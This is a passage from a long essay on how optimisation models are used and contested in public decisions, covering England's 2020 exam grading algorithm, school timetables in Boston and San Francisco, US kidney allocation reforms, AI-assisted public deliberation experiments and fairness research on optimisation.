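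English officials tried to widen the grounds for appeal beyond mistakes. Ofqual's guidance of 6 August let a school argue that its past pupils were too unlike its present ones. On results day Williamson sent a letter that called the existing appeals "robust" and ordered a new kind, through which pupils could claim the grade they had got in a mock exam. This would have released some pupils from the objective altogether, but only those whose schools had happened to hold a suitable mock. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours, according to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*. MacNamara thinks officials were wrong to leave exceptional pupils to the appeals process when they could have dealt with the problem before issuing any grades.

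### The reversal and the blame

On 17 August Williamson abandoned the model. Pupils would now get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's, as Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records. Slater says that two days earlier Williamson had expected to withstand the anger, but public pressure made that impossible. As with Boston's school timetable, protest forced a change that no individual appeal could have.

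The reversal also disadvantaged pupils at schools that had graded strictly, who now competed for university places with pupils at schools that had predicted nothing below an A. Hardly anyone protested on their behalf, partly because few of them could know they had lost out, so nobody had to answer for the unfairness.

The prime minister, Boris Johnson, told pupils later that month that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades. Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned on 25 August. Collier (2020) wrote to Williamson that she should step aside and let new leadership take on the challenges ahead. The next day the cabinet secretary told Slater that the prime minister wanted him out. Slater thinks this was unfair and says talk of removing him had begun before the exam controversy. Williamson remained education secretary until September 2021.

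The minister who chose the aim kept his job for another year, while the regulator who carried it out lost hers within days. Collier may still share the blame, because although Ofqual had to take account of the minister's policy by law, it was independent and it designed the model. Slater says that ministers could not decide the model's details because the law kept them at a distance. Ofqual also had to balance its own duties to maintain standards and to promote public confidence in qualifications. Ofqual (2025) accepts that these duties can conflict, and says that its role is then to explain outcomes the public finds unpalatable.

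In a note dated a week after the reversal, MacNamara divided the blame more carefully than Johnson had. The decision to resist grade inflation, MacNamara wrote, made a difficult summer likely from the start and, combined with the model's technical faults, destroyed public confidence. The education department had questioned Ofqual about exceptional pupils and equality but never tested the technical side, and MacNamara doubted that the department understood the model. Ofqual did not publish a technical account until results day. In Bovens's terms, the forum that should have questioned the agency lacked the information and expertise to do so until it was too late.

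Those involved still disagree about who knew what. Jon Coles, who runs the country's largest group of academy schools, told the inquiry that he had warned Williamson of "serious unfairness" and that Williamson replied it was probably too late to do anything. Williamson does not recall saying so, and blames "groupthink" about standardising grades, according to Tes' *Williamson admits ‘many mistakes’ made in DfE Covid response* (2025). He also said people had not understood the scale of the unfairness. This fits poorly with Slater's account, though a minister could accept disappointment in general without foreseeing drops of three or four grades. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry expects to publish its findings in 2027, according to its *Structure of the Inquiry*.

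Johnson told the same inquiry in 2025 that the algorithm did not work, as the BBC reported. For some pupils, it plainly did not. But "mutant" suggests that the model had departed from its instructions, when it had come close to producing the distribution the government asked for. Ofqual's next move suggests that the instructions were a large part of the problem. In December 2020, its new acting head put public confidence above standards for 2021, a step she called unprecedented, and planned for grades to stay near the higher level of 2020 (Stacey, 2020, *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP*).

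### "It was optimal"

Ofqual could truthfully say that it had picked the most accurate of the models it tested. Such a claim fully answers the complaint that the government could have done better on its own terms, but not the objection of a pupil who rejects those terms. Laufer and colleagues point out that swapping "minimise" for "maximise" in an optimisation problem gives a new solution that is just as optimal as the old one. In the four villages, maximising the average journey would put the clinics at Colne and Dean, sixteen minutes away on average. They consider it a category error to call a plan optimal without saying what it is optimal for.

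They also warn that people can fit a model to a decision they have already made, by narrowing the options and framing the objective until the model recommends it. Suppose the minister has privately promised clinics to Burton and Colne, a plan that minimises neither the average nor the longest journey. If an analyst requires one clinic to stand on land the ministry owns in Burton, and then asks for the shortest average journey, the program will select Burton and Colne from the three remaining plans.

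The data are right and the program has no bugs, but nobody could tell from the formula whether the land was a reason for the decision or an excuse for it. It would help to know when the analyst added the constraint and how much it lengthens journeys. Running the program again without the constraint shows that it adds two minutes to the average journey, or 20,000 minutes in total if everyone makes one trip. If using the land saves enough money to justify the longer journeys, the plan is defensible even if the minister thought of the land afterwards, since people often find their best reasons after deciding. In that case, though, the minister could not honestly claim that the program had led to the decision.

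The exam case resembles this in a weaker form, since Ofqual compared models only after the minister had fixed the aim. MacNamara was struck that nobody had tested the bigger questions about what the department was trying to achieve, and contrasted its strictness over grades with the government's generosity to workers whose jobs had stopped. Slater remembers more debate, and says officials put several alternatives to ministers, including teachers' own assessments. Either way, Ofqual could not determine by testing the models' accuracy whether keeping the distribution of grades steady was worth the harm to individuals.

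### Reasons that other people could accept

If "it was optimal" is not enough to justify a decision, officials need another standard, and Reuben Binns proposes one in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (2018). Any algorithm that affects people contains judgements about evidence and values that some of them will not share. Officials who appeal only to their own values give those people no reason to accept the result, but no government could satisfy everyone's personal standards. Binns therefore turns to public reason, the idea, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that people with power over others should justify how they use it by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or wider view of life.

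Under this standard, a minister could not defend the clinic sites by citing scripture or by pointing out that Ashby votes for the governing party. The standard also excludes "the computer found it", which is not a principle. A minister could argue that grades should mean the same from one year to the next, because people of almost any outlook have an interest in qualifications that employers trust.

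But most people could also accept the principle that a pupil's grade should depend on their own work. The two principles conflicted in 2020, and both passed the test. The objectives of shortening the average journey and shortening the longest journey also pass it. Public reason can rule out a bad argument for an objective, but the disputes that remain when an optimiser works as intended mostly have good arguments on both sides. People may also disagree about who counts as reasonable, and a government will be tempted to leave out whoever objects most.

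A defender of Binns could reply that the standard was meant to settle what officials owe to the people who lose, not to pick a winner. Under that standard, somebody would have had to tell a brilliant pupil at a weak school that an A* was out of reach because no one there had earned one before. Ofqual had part of an answer. When respondents to its consultation raised this problem, it concluded that it could not correct for such pupils without creating unfairness elsewhere. To meet Binns's standard, it would have needed to show how much unfairness, and to whom. This would have been useful in the spring, when there was still time to change the model.

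### What the law covers

The best-known legal rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, including where a law authorises the decision, but people generally keep some safeguards, such as human review. Dean's residents could hardly use this right, because a committee voted for the clinic plan, so the decision was not solely automated, and the program used travel times and population totals rather than anyone's personal file.

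Officials cannot always avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by signing off on a program's output. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply when officials approve whatever score a program gives an applicant. But Article 22 only covers decisions about particular people, so it does not apply to a list of clinic sites.

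England's exam grades were a much closer case, because the model used data about individuals and greatly affected them. Britain's data protection regulator said that August that Ofqual maintained no automated decision-making had taken place, since teachers and exam board staff were involved. The government dropped the model before any court could rule on this. Britain has since loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human review. But a reviewer who must apply the same formula can do no more for the pupil who came twentieth than the appeals process could.

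Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so having a committee vote on a program's output would not exempt the program. Before using such a system, a federal department must publish an assessment of its likely effects on communities as well as individuals. Someone must therefore account for the whole system while they can still change its objective. But the directive concerns administrative decisions that affect people's rights, privileges or interests, and lawyers could argue about whether choosing a clinic site is such a decision. It also binds only the federal government, while Canada's provinces run most health services.

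The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions that significantly affect them, even if a human has the final say. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate what students have learned or assess who qualifies for public benefits. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most systems on the list. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

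The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include planning where to put clinics. Many optimisers may not even count as AI under the Act, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some systems that speed up well-established methods of mathematical optimisation. A ministry that used linear programming to decide which hospitals should treat children could plausibly argue that the Act did not apply, even if the decision affected many families.

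Ordinary judicial review applies whatever technology officials use, and it covers general policies as well as individual decisions. A court asks whether officials had the legal power to act, followed a fair process, considered what the law required and reached a rational decision. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), Britain's Supreme Court found a council's consultation on cutting council tax support unlawful because it had not told people about the alternatives the council had rejected. A ministry that consults only on the plan its optimiser ranks highest could lose on similar grounds. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a Welsh police force that had not done enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased. Both rulings concern what officials did before deciding, the stage at which optimised policies are often most open to challenge.

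Courts occasionally go further and reject a rule that officials have applied correctly. Four single mothers challenged how the British government calculated Universal Credit, a monthly welfare benefit. When a payday fell on a weekend or holiday, their employers paid them early, so the program sometimes counted two months' wages in one month and none in the next. Their benefit payments swung up and down, and some of the women lost money overall. The wages on file were accurate and the calculation followed the regulations, but in *Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal held that it was irrational for the government to leave the problem unsolved.

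The judges stressed that such cases are rare, and hardly anyone would defend the result in *Johnson* on its merits. Minimising the average journey, by contrast, is a rational goal, and so is minimising the longest. If Dean's residents won because the ministry had consulted badly, the court would normally send the decision back to the minister, who could consult properly and then again choose to minimise the average journey.

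## Who should set the objective, and how the public can take part

If a court sends the clinic plan back to the minister, somebody still has to choose between minimising the average journey and minimising the longest one. Most people would give that choice to the minister, whom voters can remove. Some would give it to experts, who understand the trade-offs, and others to the people affected, who have to live with the result. A government could also ask everyone for their preferences and use a formula to combine the answers.

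### Officials, experts and the people affected

Elected officials have the best claim to the final decision, because they answer to Ashby as well as to Dean. But the right to choose an objective does not help them find a good one. Boston's school committee approved its timetable policy before it saw which schools would open two hours earlier, and some members soon wanted to reconsider.

Henrik Skaug Sætra makes a limited case for rule by experts, with AI as the expert, in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Politics involves vast amounts of data and consequences that nobody fully understands, and Sætra thinks AI might handle these better than people. He considers five objections, including that legitimate government requires participation, that machines are not moral beings, and that such a system would lack accountability. He concludes that none is decisive,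 as long as people keep control of the system, have a backup, and set society's direction and basic goals themselves.

That last condition is hard to meet. Bostonians mostly agreed on the basic goals for school start times, but not on how much each should count. If people set the goals and a machine works out the rest, the machine would decide most of the questions that were disputed in Boston.

Even if an AI system chose well, people could object that they had no control over the choice. Suppose a panel of experts secretly picked the same clinic plan that the four villages would have agreed on after a long debate. The residents would get the same clinics but would be unable to change anything if they came to disagree. Someone who cares only about outcomes will see no loss. A defender of experts can add that hardly anyone wants to spend their free time on details such as bus timetables, and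 that people who delegate a decision still govern themselves. The point about delegation seems right if people can take the decision back, which the residents in this example cannot.

Experts also have values. When American officials were rewriting the rules for allocating kidneys, many doctors wanted to maximise the years of life gained because they considered every year of life equally valuable. That is a moral view, and medical training gives doctors no special authority over it. David Robinson, who studies how governments use algorithms, describes the episode in a Russell Sage Foundation interview, *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, and argues that everyone a rule affects should have some voice in setting it.

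Giving people a say in a policy doesn't give them the power to block it, and much depends on what they have a say in. In the early 1960s Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, had four dialysis machines and far more dying patients than they could treat. He let doctors decide who was medically eligible, then had a committee of local people, including a minister, a housewife and a banker, choose among those patients. The committee had no clear rules, and reports suggested that it favoured men with jobs and families. It closed after a public outcry. Scribner was probably right that doctors aren't the only people who can make ethical decisions, but the committee could have chosen a rule for all patients instead of judging them individually.

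Combining stated preferences needs no committee and can include far more people, but whoever chooses the form they fill in settles part of the objective. *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism* (Robertson, Albiston and colleagues) drew on 27 interviews about school assignment in two American districts, where parents rank the schools they want. It found that a ranked list can express what a family wants for its own child but not a wish for integrated schools across the city. Ranking schools well also takes time and research, which is harder for poorer parents to manage.

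### San Francisco's timetable

Officials may not know what they want until they see some plans. Interactive optimisation lets them respond to each plan by changing the objective or a constraint, and the program then searches again. Suppose the minister asks for the lowest average journey time and gets clinics at Ashby and Colne. People in Dean would have to travel for half an hour, so the minister rules out any journey over twenty-five minutes. The program now returns Burton and Dean, and the average doubles to ten minutes. The minister could accept that, decide that half an hour was tolerable after all, or ask about a third clinic. With clinics at Ashby, Colne and Dean, the average would be two minutes and the longest journey ten.

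San Francisco used this method to change its school start times. In December 2020 the district asked for help from Arthur Delarue, who had worked on Boston's buses. Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin describe the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Lian lists the method's three parts: a fast algorithm, a way to generate many different schedules close to the best, and an interface for exploring them.

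For speed, the team used a much simpler estimate of bus costs than in Boston. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue teaches, the program could then produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with half an hour in Boston. The team narrowed more than a septillion possible schedules to a few thousand good ones. Officials ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to impose conditions, looked at the best schedules that remained, and changed the conditions. Delarue says the team aimed to find schedules that were "good enough" and would not greatly increase the bus budget, and to let people who knew the district choose among them.

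District leaders made that choice by April 2021. Every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30, whereas the district had previously used as many as 19 start times. The schedule also aligned the finish times of many nearby elementary schools so that their teachers could train together. The district expected to save about $3 million a year on buses and eventually saved nearly $5.5 million.

The new timetable covered all 133 schools, but many of them barely moved. SFUSD (2021), the school district, broke down the changes for 127 schools when it announced them that May:

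| Change in start time | Schools |
|---|---|
| None | 48 |
| Less than 10 minutes | 9 |
| 15 to 30 minutes | 18 |
| 40 to 50 minutes | 37 |
| An hour or more | 15 |

In Boston, 105 of 125 schools would have moved, by a median of one hour.

Most of the elementary-school families and staff who answered a 2022 survey approved of the changes, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). *Surprise?* (2023), a student's poster on the results, reports an average rating of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Families averaged 4.09 if they got their first choice of start time, 2.73 if they got their second and 1.84 if they got their third. Asian families averaged 3.41 and African American families 2.98. The poster counts 6,304 responses, while the designers refer to a survey of about 27,000 people. If the larger figure is the number who received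 the survey, as it may be, a little under a quarter replied.

The survey went only to schools with younger children, so it did not cover the teenagers the reform was meant to help. Evidence on them comes from California as a whole. *Breaking the Early Bell*, a study of the state law that required later starts, found that the share of students who slept at least eight hours rose by 13 per cent, but its estimates of the effects on mental health were too imprecise to be conclusive. These benefits come from starting later, regardless of how a district sets its timetable.

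### Why the timetable survived

The designers credit the interactive method for San Francisco's success, but the city differed from Boston, where the plan failed, in several other ways. California had passed a law requiring high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 from July 2022, so San Francisco could not keep its old timetable. The pandemic had closed its classrooms, and families had not followed their usual hours for more than a year. Far fewer schools faced a large change than in Boston, and none would open before 7:50, whereas Boston had planned to open 29 elementary schools at 7:15.

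Other Californian districts weaken the case further. A campaigner for later starts told LAist's *Do later school start times help California students?* that most of them had no such experts to call on. The law applied to them too, so a district could evidently change its hours without an interactive optimiser. The tool's effect on the budget is easier to believe, because spacing out start times lets each bus serve three schools, and the tool was built for problems like finding a spacing that officials would also accept.

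It is also doubtful that the public took much part. *Let's Have a Conversation*, which Martin co-wrote, lists parents and principals among those who used the tools, but the other accounts describe policymakers and district leaders using the spreadsheet. In April 2022, eight months after the new hours began, the district asked families for their views on the three start times (SFUSD, 2022). San Francisco is good evidence that officials can use an optimiser to work out what they want, but much weaker evidence that citizens can.

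Letting officials add conditions also makes it easier for them to fit the model to a decision they have already made, so a district should record who asked for each condition.

### Rewriting the kidney rules

Patients had a much larger part in the American kidney rules, which Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). More than 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and a national program decides who is offered each one from a dead donor. By 2003 the program was plainly wasteful. It often gave a young, healthy kidney to an old patient who would not live to use most of it, and an old kidney to a young patient who would then need another. Officials began a rewrite that took until 4 December 2014. In a talk at Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson goes through the three main proposals:

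| Proposal | Who comes first | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant | The patient who would gain the most years of life | The committees rejected it |
| 20/80 | For the best fifth of kidneys, the youngest and healthiest patients. For the rest, patients close to the donor in age | Dropped as age discrimination |
| The rule adopted in 2014 | The same for the best fifth. For the rest, mostly whoever has waited longest | In force from December 2014 |

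Hundreds of people discussed the first proposal at a hotel in Dallas in February 2007. Clive Grawe, a traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, was the first speaker without a medical degree or a doctorate. He argued that the proposal would punish him for looking after himself, because by the time his kidneys failed he would be too old to rank highly. His daughters had the same disease and would face the same penalty.

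Robinson says that officials abandoned the pure life-years approach after that meeting, but it is hard to know how much Grawe's speech mattered. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) dates one version of the proposal to 2008, so the idea lasted for a while after the Dallas meeting. An independent group of analysts had also simulated the plan and found that it would triple the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties and roughly halve the share going to people over 50. Robinson thinks the clarity of that forecast led the committees to reject the plan. Grawe's complaint and the simulation were probably both needed, since the simulation showed who would lose and Grawe explained why that might be unfair.

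The second proposal failed for a different reason. The federal government argued that matching by age would break the law against age discrimination in federally funded programs. Patients had raised similar concerns, but no public meeting could overrule the government's objection.

Participants did not end up agreeing. Robinson describes the result as "earned, mutual acquiescence" and says that people were worn down until they would accept an imperfect compromise. Their acceptance has some value, because they had heard one another out and some had changed their minds. But about a fifth of patients die within a year of starting dialysis, so many of the people with most at stake in 2004 would have died before they could accept the compromise in 2014. The rules would mostly govern people who had not yet fallen ill.

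### What ten years of debate cost

Nobody seems to have calculated how many years of life patients lost because of the delay. At the rate of the time, roughly 10,000 transplants a year, the old rules would have allocated about 100,000 kidneys during the debate, and many went to badly matched patients.

Some of the harm from the delay in changing the rules looks avoidable. The old rules counted waiting time from the day a patient joined the list, which favoured people with good doctors. The new rules count from the start of dialysis if that came first, which helped people who had joined the list late. Robinson reports that the gap between races in the chance of getting a transplant narrowed greatly after 2014. The change in how waiting time was counted did not depend on the outcome of the argument about age, so officials could perhaps have made it years earlier.

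The debate also largely overlooked geography. The country was divided into zones, and a kidney usually went to someone in the donor's zone. Of the factors that were not supposed to affect a patient's chances, the zone mattered most, yet Robinson found hardly any discussion of it in thousands of pages of records. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to someone farther from the donor. Within a week the transplant network replaced the zones for lungs with circles around each donor's hospital. It did the same for kidneys in March 2021, using circles with a radius of 250 nautical miles.

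In 2023, the network made another correction by telling hospitals to give waiting time back to Black patients. A common formula had adjusted for race in a way that made their kidneys look healthier than they were, so they got a place on the list later than they should have. As with the zones, people had spent ten years arguing about how to rank patients, while unfairness came from inputs to the ranking that were taken as given.

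The court in Holman's lawsuit could act quickly because the case for the zones was so weak. It changed more in a week than the committees had in years, which can make the public process look pointless. But both sides had stronger cases in the argument between life-years and equal chances, and a judge who settled that argument in a week would have been imposing a view.

### Asking AI what people would accept

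Since 2022, researchers have tried to get some of the benefits of public debate faster by training AI to find rules that people will vote for. In an early experiment, *Human-centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind gave four players money, usually in unequal amounts, and let them decide how much to pay into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a rule divided it among the players. The researchers used data from earlier players to model how people contribute and vote, then had an AI search for the rule that would win the most votes.

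New players tried the AI's rule alongside rules that people had designed, and a majority preferred the AI's. It beat both an equal split and paying people in proportion to what they put in. It based payouts mainly on the share of their own money that players contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well, and anyone who held most of their money back got very little.

The experiment shows only that the rule was popular, though many people would also call it fair. In most games one player started out richer than the other three, so a rule that favoured the three had an advantage in the vote. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority. They themselves chose the AI's objective, which was to win votes.

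Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to political opinions with a system they called the Habermas Machine. It drafted statements that a group might endorse, then revised them after members criticised a draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But people who endorse a statement supporting "fair access to clinics" may still disagree about where the clinics should go.

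More recent work uses language models to stand in for the public. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin had AI agents play principals, parents and officials in a small version of the San Francisco problem, with ten schools and 59,049 possible timetables. Each agent had a hidden formula for what it valued but described its preferences as a person might, for example by saying it was worried about an earlier start. Another agent proposed timetables. Over a whole conversation, 65 per cent of the time it found the timetable that the simulated person valued most. After a single exchange, it did so only 17 per cent of the time, even when the simulated person tried to explain everything at once.

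This supports asking people to react to plans and not just fill in a form. But the simulated people had fixed preferences for the conversation to uncover, and a real parent may have no settled view on whether ten minutes of sleep is worth a more crowded bus. Each conversation also served only one simulated person, so the experiment did not test what to do when a principal and a parent want different things.

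In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents represent real people. An agent interviewed each person and then argued for that person's views in a group of agents, while another AI drafted the policy. In a first trial with simulated people and open-ended policy statements, the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment in all 1,000 discussions. The researchers then switched to having the agents divide a budget among four priorities, where more for one means less for another.

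In almost 6,000 budget discussions, again with simulated people, the researchers measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person wanted. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the match would be 80 per cent, because the two budgets differ on where a fifth of the money goes. People had more influence if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for specific numbers. They also had more influence if their agent spoke later or ran on a particular company's model, but none of these factors is a good reason for a government to spend money differently.

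The researchers then ran three versions with 746 Americans, who rated each out of ten. Speaking for themselves in the discussion scored 7.6, having an agent speak for them scored 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone scored 6.1. People rated the first two about equally fair. But people speaking for themselves joined a discussion with four AI agents and no other people, so the study did not compare agents with an ordinary public meeting. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer agents or such a meeting, opinion split evenly.

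Participants also changed their preferred budgets slightly more when they took part directly, by an average of 15.4 percentage points compared with 13.9. This difference points to a limit on what agents can do. Robinson concludes from the kidney rules that debate creates opinions as well as collecting them. An agent that interviews someone before a debate cannot report the opinions they would have formed after hearing Grawe.

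### Who turns up, and what they can judge

Robinson suspects that the people with time for a community meeting on a Tuesday evening are mostly patients who already have good care. Surveys reach more people but have a similar problem. In San Francisco, the share of families who replied ranged from under a tenth at some schools to almost half at others, and satisfaction tended to be slightly lower at schools where more families replied. In the poster, reweighting the results to match the district's population barely changed the averages. This suggests that differences in who replied by race and language did not distort the averages much, but reweighting cannot correct for people who replied because they were annoyed.

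The people invited to take part must also be able to judge what they are asked. *CONSENSUS Project* (Tserpes, 2015) describes a small test of this, using an online game about biofuel and road-funding policies. The 53 players understood at once how to rank goals such as cheaper food and lower emissions, but they struggled when shown actual policies and asked which best served their ranking.

San Francisco's plan to redraw its school zones suggests that governments should consult people about policies as well as goals, rather than leave the policies to a program. *Optimization Meets Participation*, by Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo, reports that people there often could not say how closely the zones should match in race or income until they saw maps, and that exact racial balance was impossible. Some trade-offs were visible only in the results. Maps with six or seven large zones reduced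 the number of high-poverty schools, while a map with 18 small ones put many more children within half a mile of school. In a later talk of the same title, Lo criticises the usual practice of asking for preferences before anyone has seen a feasible map.

The two findings are compatible if people find it easy to rank goals because ranking doesn't commit them to anything. A player who ranks food prices above forests has not yet seen how much forest would be lost as a result. Officials would learn more by showing people a few quite different plans, in plain terms, and asking which they could accept.

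### The outvoted village

Even a perfectly informed public can treat a minority badly. Suppose everyone in the four villages votes, and each person prefers whichever plan gives them the shorter journey. The plan to put clinics at Ashby and Colne would beat each of the other five in a head-to-head vote, and would win by 7,000 to 3,000 against the plan for Burton and Dean.

If Dean were instead two hours beyond Colne, the Ashby and Colne plan would average fourteen minutes, because Dean's people would travel so far, while Burton and Dean would still average ten. An optimiser that minimises the average journey would therefore switch to Burton and Dean. The vote would not change, since the same 7,000 people would still prefer Ashby and Colne. A vote takes no account of how much each person loses, so here it would be harder on Dean than the objective its residents complained about.

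People do not always vote for their own convenience, and Ashby's residents might give up ten minutes to spare Dean two hours. But a government should not have to rely on that. Before the vote, it could set a maximum journey time that no majority can trade away. A parliament or a court seems better suited to choosing that limit than a ballot of the villages concerned.

### When a fair process excuses an unequal result

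People who think a process was fair are more willing to accept its results. This is a good reason to involve them, but it also lets a government make an unequal result easier to accept without making it more equal. *Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, a 2026 conference paper based on surveys and interviews with San Francisco parents, argues that the city's school assignment system did this. Letting families rank schools helped make the assignments seem legitimate, but it did nothing about the inequality between those schools or the segregated neighbourhoods that contributed to it.

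The effect has limits, because many parents in the same city thought the system was opaque and unfair. We also can't tell from interviews whether families would have objected more if officials had assigned the places. Still, the experiment by Anthis and colleagues gives a similar reason for caution. Participants rated their agents' discussions as fair, but those ratings would not reveal that an agent that talks at greater length can win its owner a larger share of the budget.

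Asking people whether a process felt fair therefore cannot replace checking what it did. The American transplant system pays a separate organisation to publish who gets organs and who does not. Its reports showed that a patient's zone mattered more than it should have, in years when almost nobody in the debate was complaining about it.

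## What fairness, accountability and transparency research has said about optimisation

Researchers who study fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT) in computing often check what a system did and who came off worse. They have mostly studied systems that judge one person at a time, such as programs that help a court decide whether to jail a defendant. A smaller body of work is about optimisation itself. Some of its criticisms concern mistakes that better practice could remove, while others would apply even to a flawless optimiser.

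### From hospital jobs to risk scores

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), one of the field's founding papers, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined a national program, much like an optimiser, that assigned new American doctors to hospitals. Doctors and hospitals ranked each other, and the program looked for a stable match, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. Friedman and Nissenbaum pointed out that the hospitals' rankings had more influence than the doctors'.

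Suppose two hospitals, East and West, each have one job. Dr Lee prefers East and Dr Okafor prefers West, but East prefers Okafor and West prefers Lee. If the program has the hospitals make offers, East picks Okafor and West picks Lee. Each doctor accepts their only offer, so both hospitals get their first choice and both doctors their second. If the doctors apply instead, they get their first choices. Both matches are stable and neither involves an error, so the designers have to decide whom to favour. The real program switched to favouring doctors in the late 1990s, although economists calculated that this changed the result for only about one applicant in a thousand.

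By 2018, when the field got its own conference, its best-known example was COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The conference grew out of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, first held in 2014. After ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS in 2016, researchers had records of thousands of defendants, showing each person's score and whether they were later arrested. In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) observed that fairness research had focused "pre-eminently" on decision-making and recommender systems, which take in data about one person and return a decision or suggestion for that person.

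One likely reason for this focus is that the usual fairness tests need many decisions to compare. With the right data, researchers can count how often COMPAS wrongly labelled Black and white defendants as high risk. A ministry that picks two clinic sites makes a single decision, which has no error rate. Discrimination law also gave researchers a ready list of groups to compare, but that list would not include the people of Dean, who lose out because they live at the far end of a road. Overdorf and colleagues warn that companies can use legally protected identities to avoid more complex problems.

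### Harms outside the algorithm

Overdorf and her co-authors wanted the field to pay more attention to externalities, the economists' term for costs and benefits that fall on people outside a decision. The navigation app Waze, for example, sends drivers down residential streets to save them time. A fairness test might find that it serves drivers of every race equally well, but the test would miss the residents of those streets because they are not using the app. Boston's school timetable would similarly have saved the district money while making many parents pay more for childcare.

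Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, put this argument into mathematics. They imagine a well-meaning provider that wants to benefit society but has only an estimate of that benefit. If B is the true benefit, the harm done by a bad estimate is

ΔB = B(the system chosen using the estimate) − B(the system chosen knowing the true benefit)

which is zero at best and otherwise negative. For a class of well-behaved functions, they show that a small error in the estimate does little damage, but that doubling the error makes the damage roughly four times as large. All of this damage is a defect, because a provider with better information would avoid it.

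They also argue that harm can remain even when the provider knows everything. A facial recognition system could work equally well on every skin colour and still violate everyone's privacy. Tenants would still be at risk if a program allocated unsafe housing with perfect fairness.

This seems right, but it does not follow from the formula, which gives a ΔB of zero whenever the estimate is correct. In both examples, the problem is the available options. If the city can choose only between surveillance systems, even the best one puts people under surveillance, and if every available flat is unsafe, even the best allocation puts people in unsafe flats. If the city could choose to buy no cameras and counted privacy at its true value, it might well buy none. Dean's residents make a similar complaint when they ask why the budget stops at two clinics, and it applies however well the optimiser works.

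Kulynych and colleagues propose that people affected by a system should be able to resist it from outside, using what they call protective optimisation technologies. Some people already do this by hand. Residents have reported road closures and heavy traffic to Waze so that it sends drivers elsewhere, and Uber drivers have switched off their apps together to raise fares.

The researchers designed a more systematic defence for Leonia, a small town in New Jersey beside a busy route into New York. They represented the town as 251 junctions joined by 661 stretches of road, and looked for the cheapest set of roads to slow down:

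minimise the sum of c(r) · μ(r) over every road r, so that no route through town is quicker than the highway

Here μ(r) is 1 if the town slows road r and 0 if it does not, and c(r) is the cost of slowing it, for which they used the road's length. They assumed that Waze always picks the fastest route. If the town changed nothing, Waze would start sending drivers through Leonia when highway traffic slowed to about 31 miles an hour. If the town could make any road take up to 25 per cent longer to drive, with speed bumps for instance, the diversions would start only when highway traffic slowed to 26 miles an hour. If the limit were 75 per cent, they would start at 19.

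This defence is also an optimiser, and people could dispute its objective, which counts the roads Leonia has to slow down but not the time lost by drivers who stay on the highway or any traffic that moves to the next town. The researchers accept that such tools may only shift a harm, though they hope to shift it to where it does less damage. That hope is much weaker where supply is fixed, because a patient who inflated their liver score would take a liver from someone else.

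Their approach also makes more sense against companies than against governments, because companies may profit from the harm and have little reason to stop. People can petition, sue or vote out a government, as Boston's parents partly showed, so they have less need to feed its programs misleading data.

### A theory of justice inside the design

Economists were involved in another Boston dispute, over which school each child attends. Under the city's old method, each school first filled its places with children whose families had ranked it first. A family that ranked a popular school first and didn't get in could therefore lose its second choice to families that had ranked that second school first. In 2005 the district adopted deferred acceptance, the method that matches doctors to hospitals, with families as the applicants. Families could then rank schools in their true order of preference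 without hurting their chances.

The new method came from mechanism design, the branch of economics that writes rules under which people pursuing their own interests produce a desired result. Hitzig (2019), in *The normative gap*, argues that such rules can put an elaborate theory of justice into practice. Hitzig draws on a distinction between ideal theory, which describes what justice requires in a well-ordered society, and non-ideal theory, which starts from existing injustices. According to *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), Hitzig's argument is that methods that try to satisfy students' preferences assume a principle of equal opportunity, which may not match the district's or the community's idea of justice.

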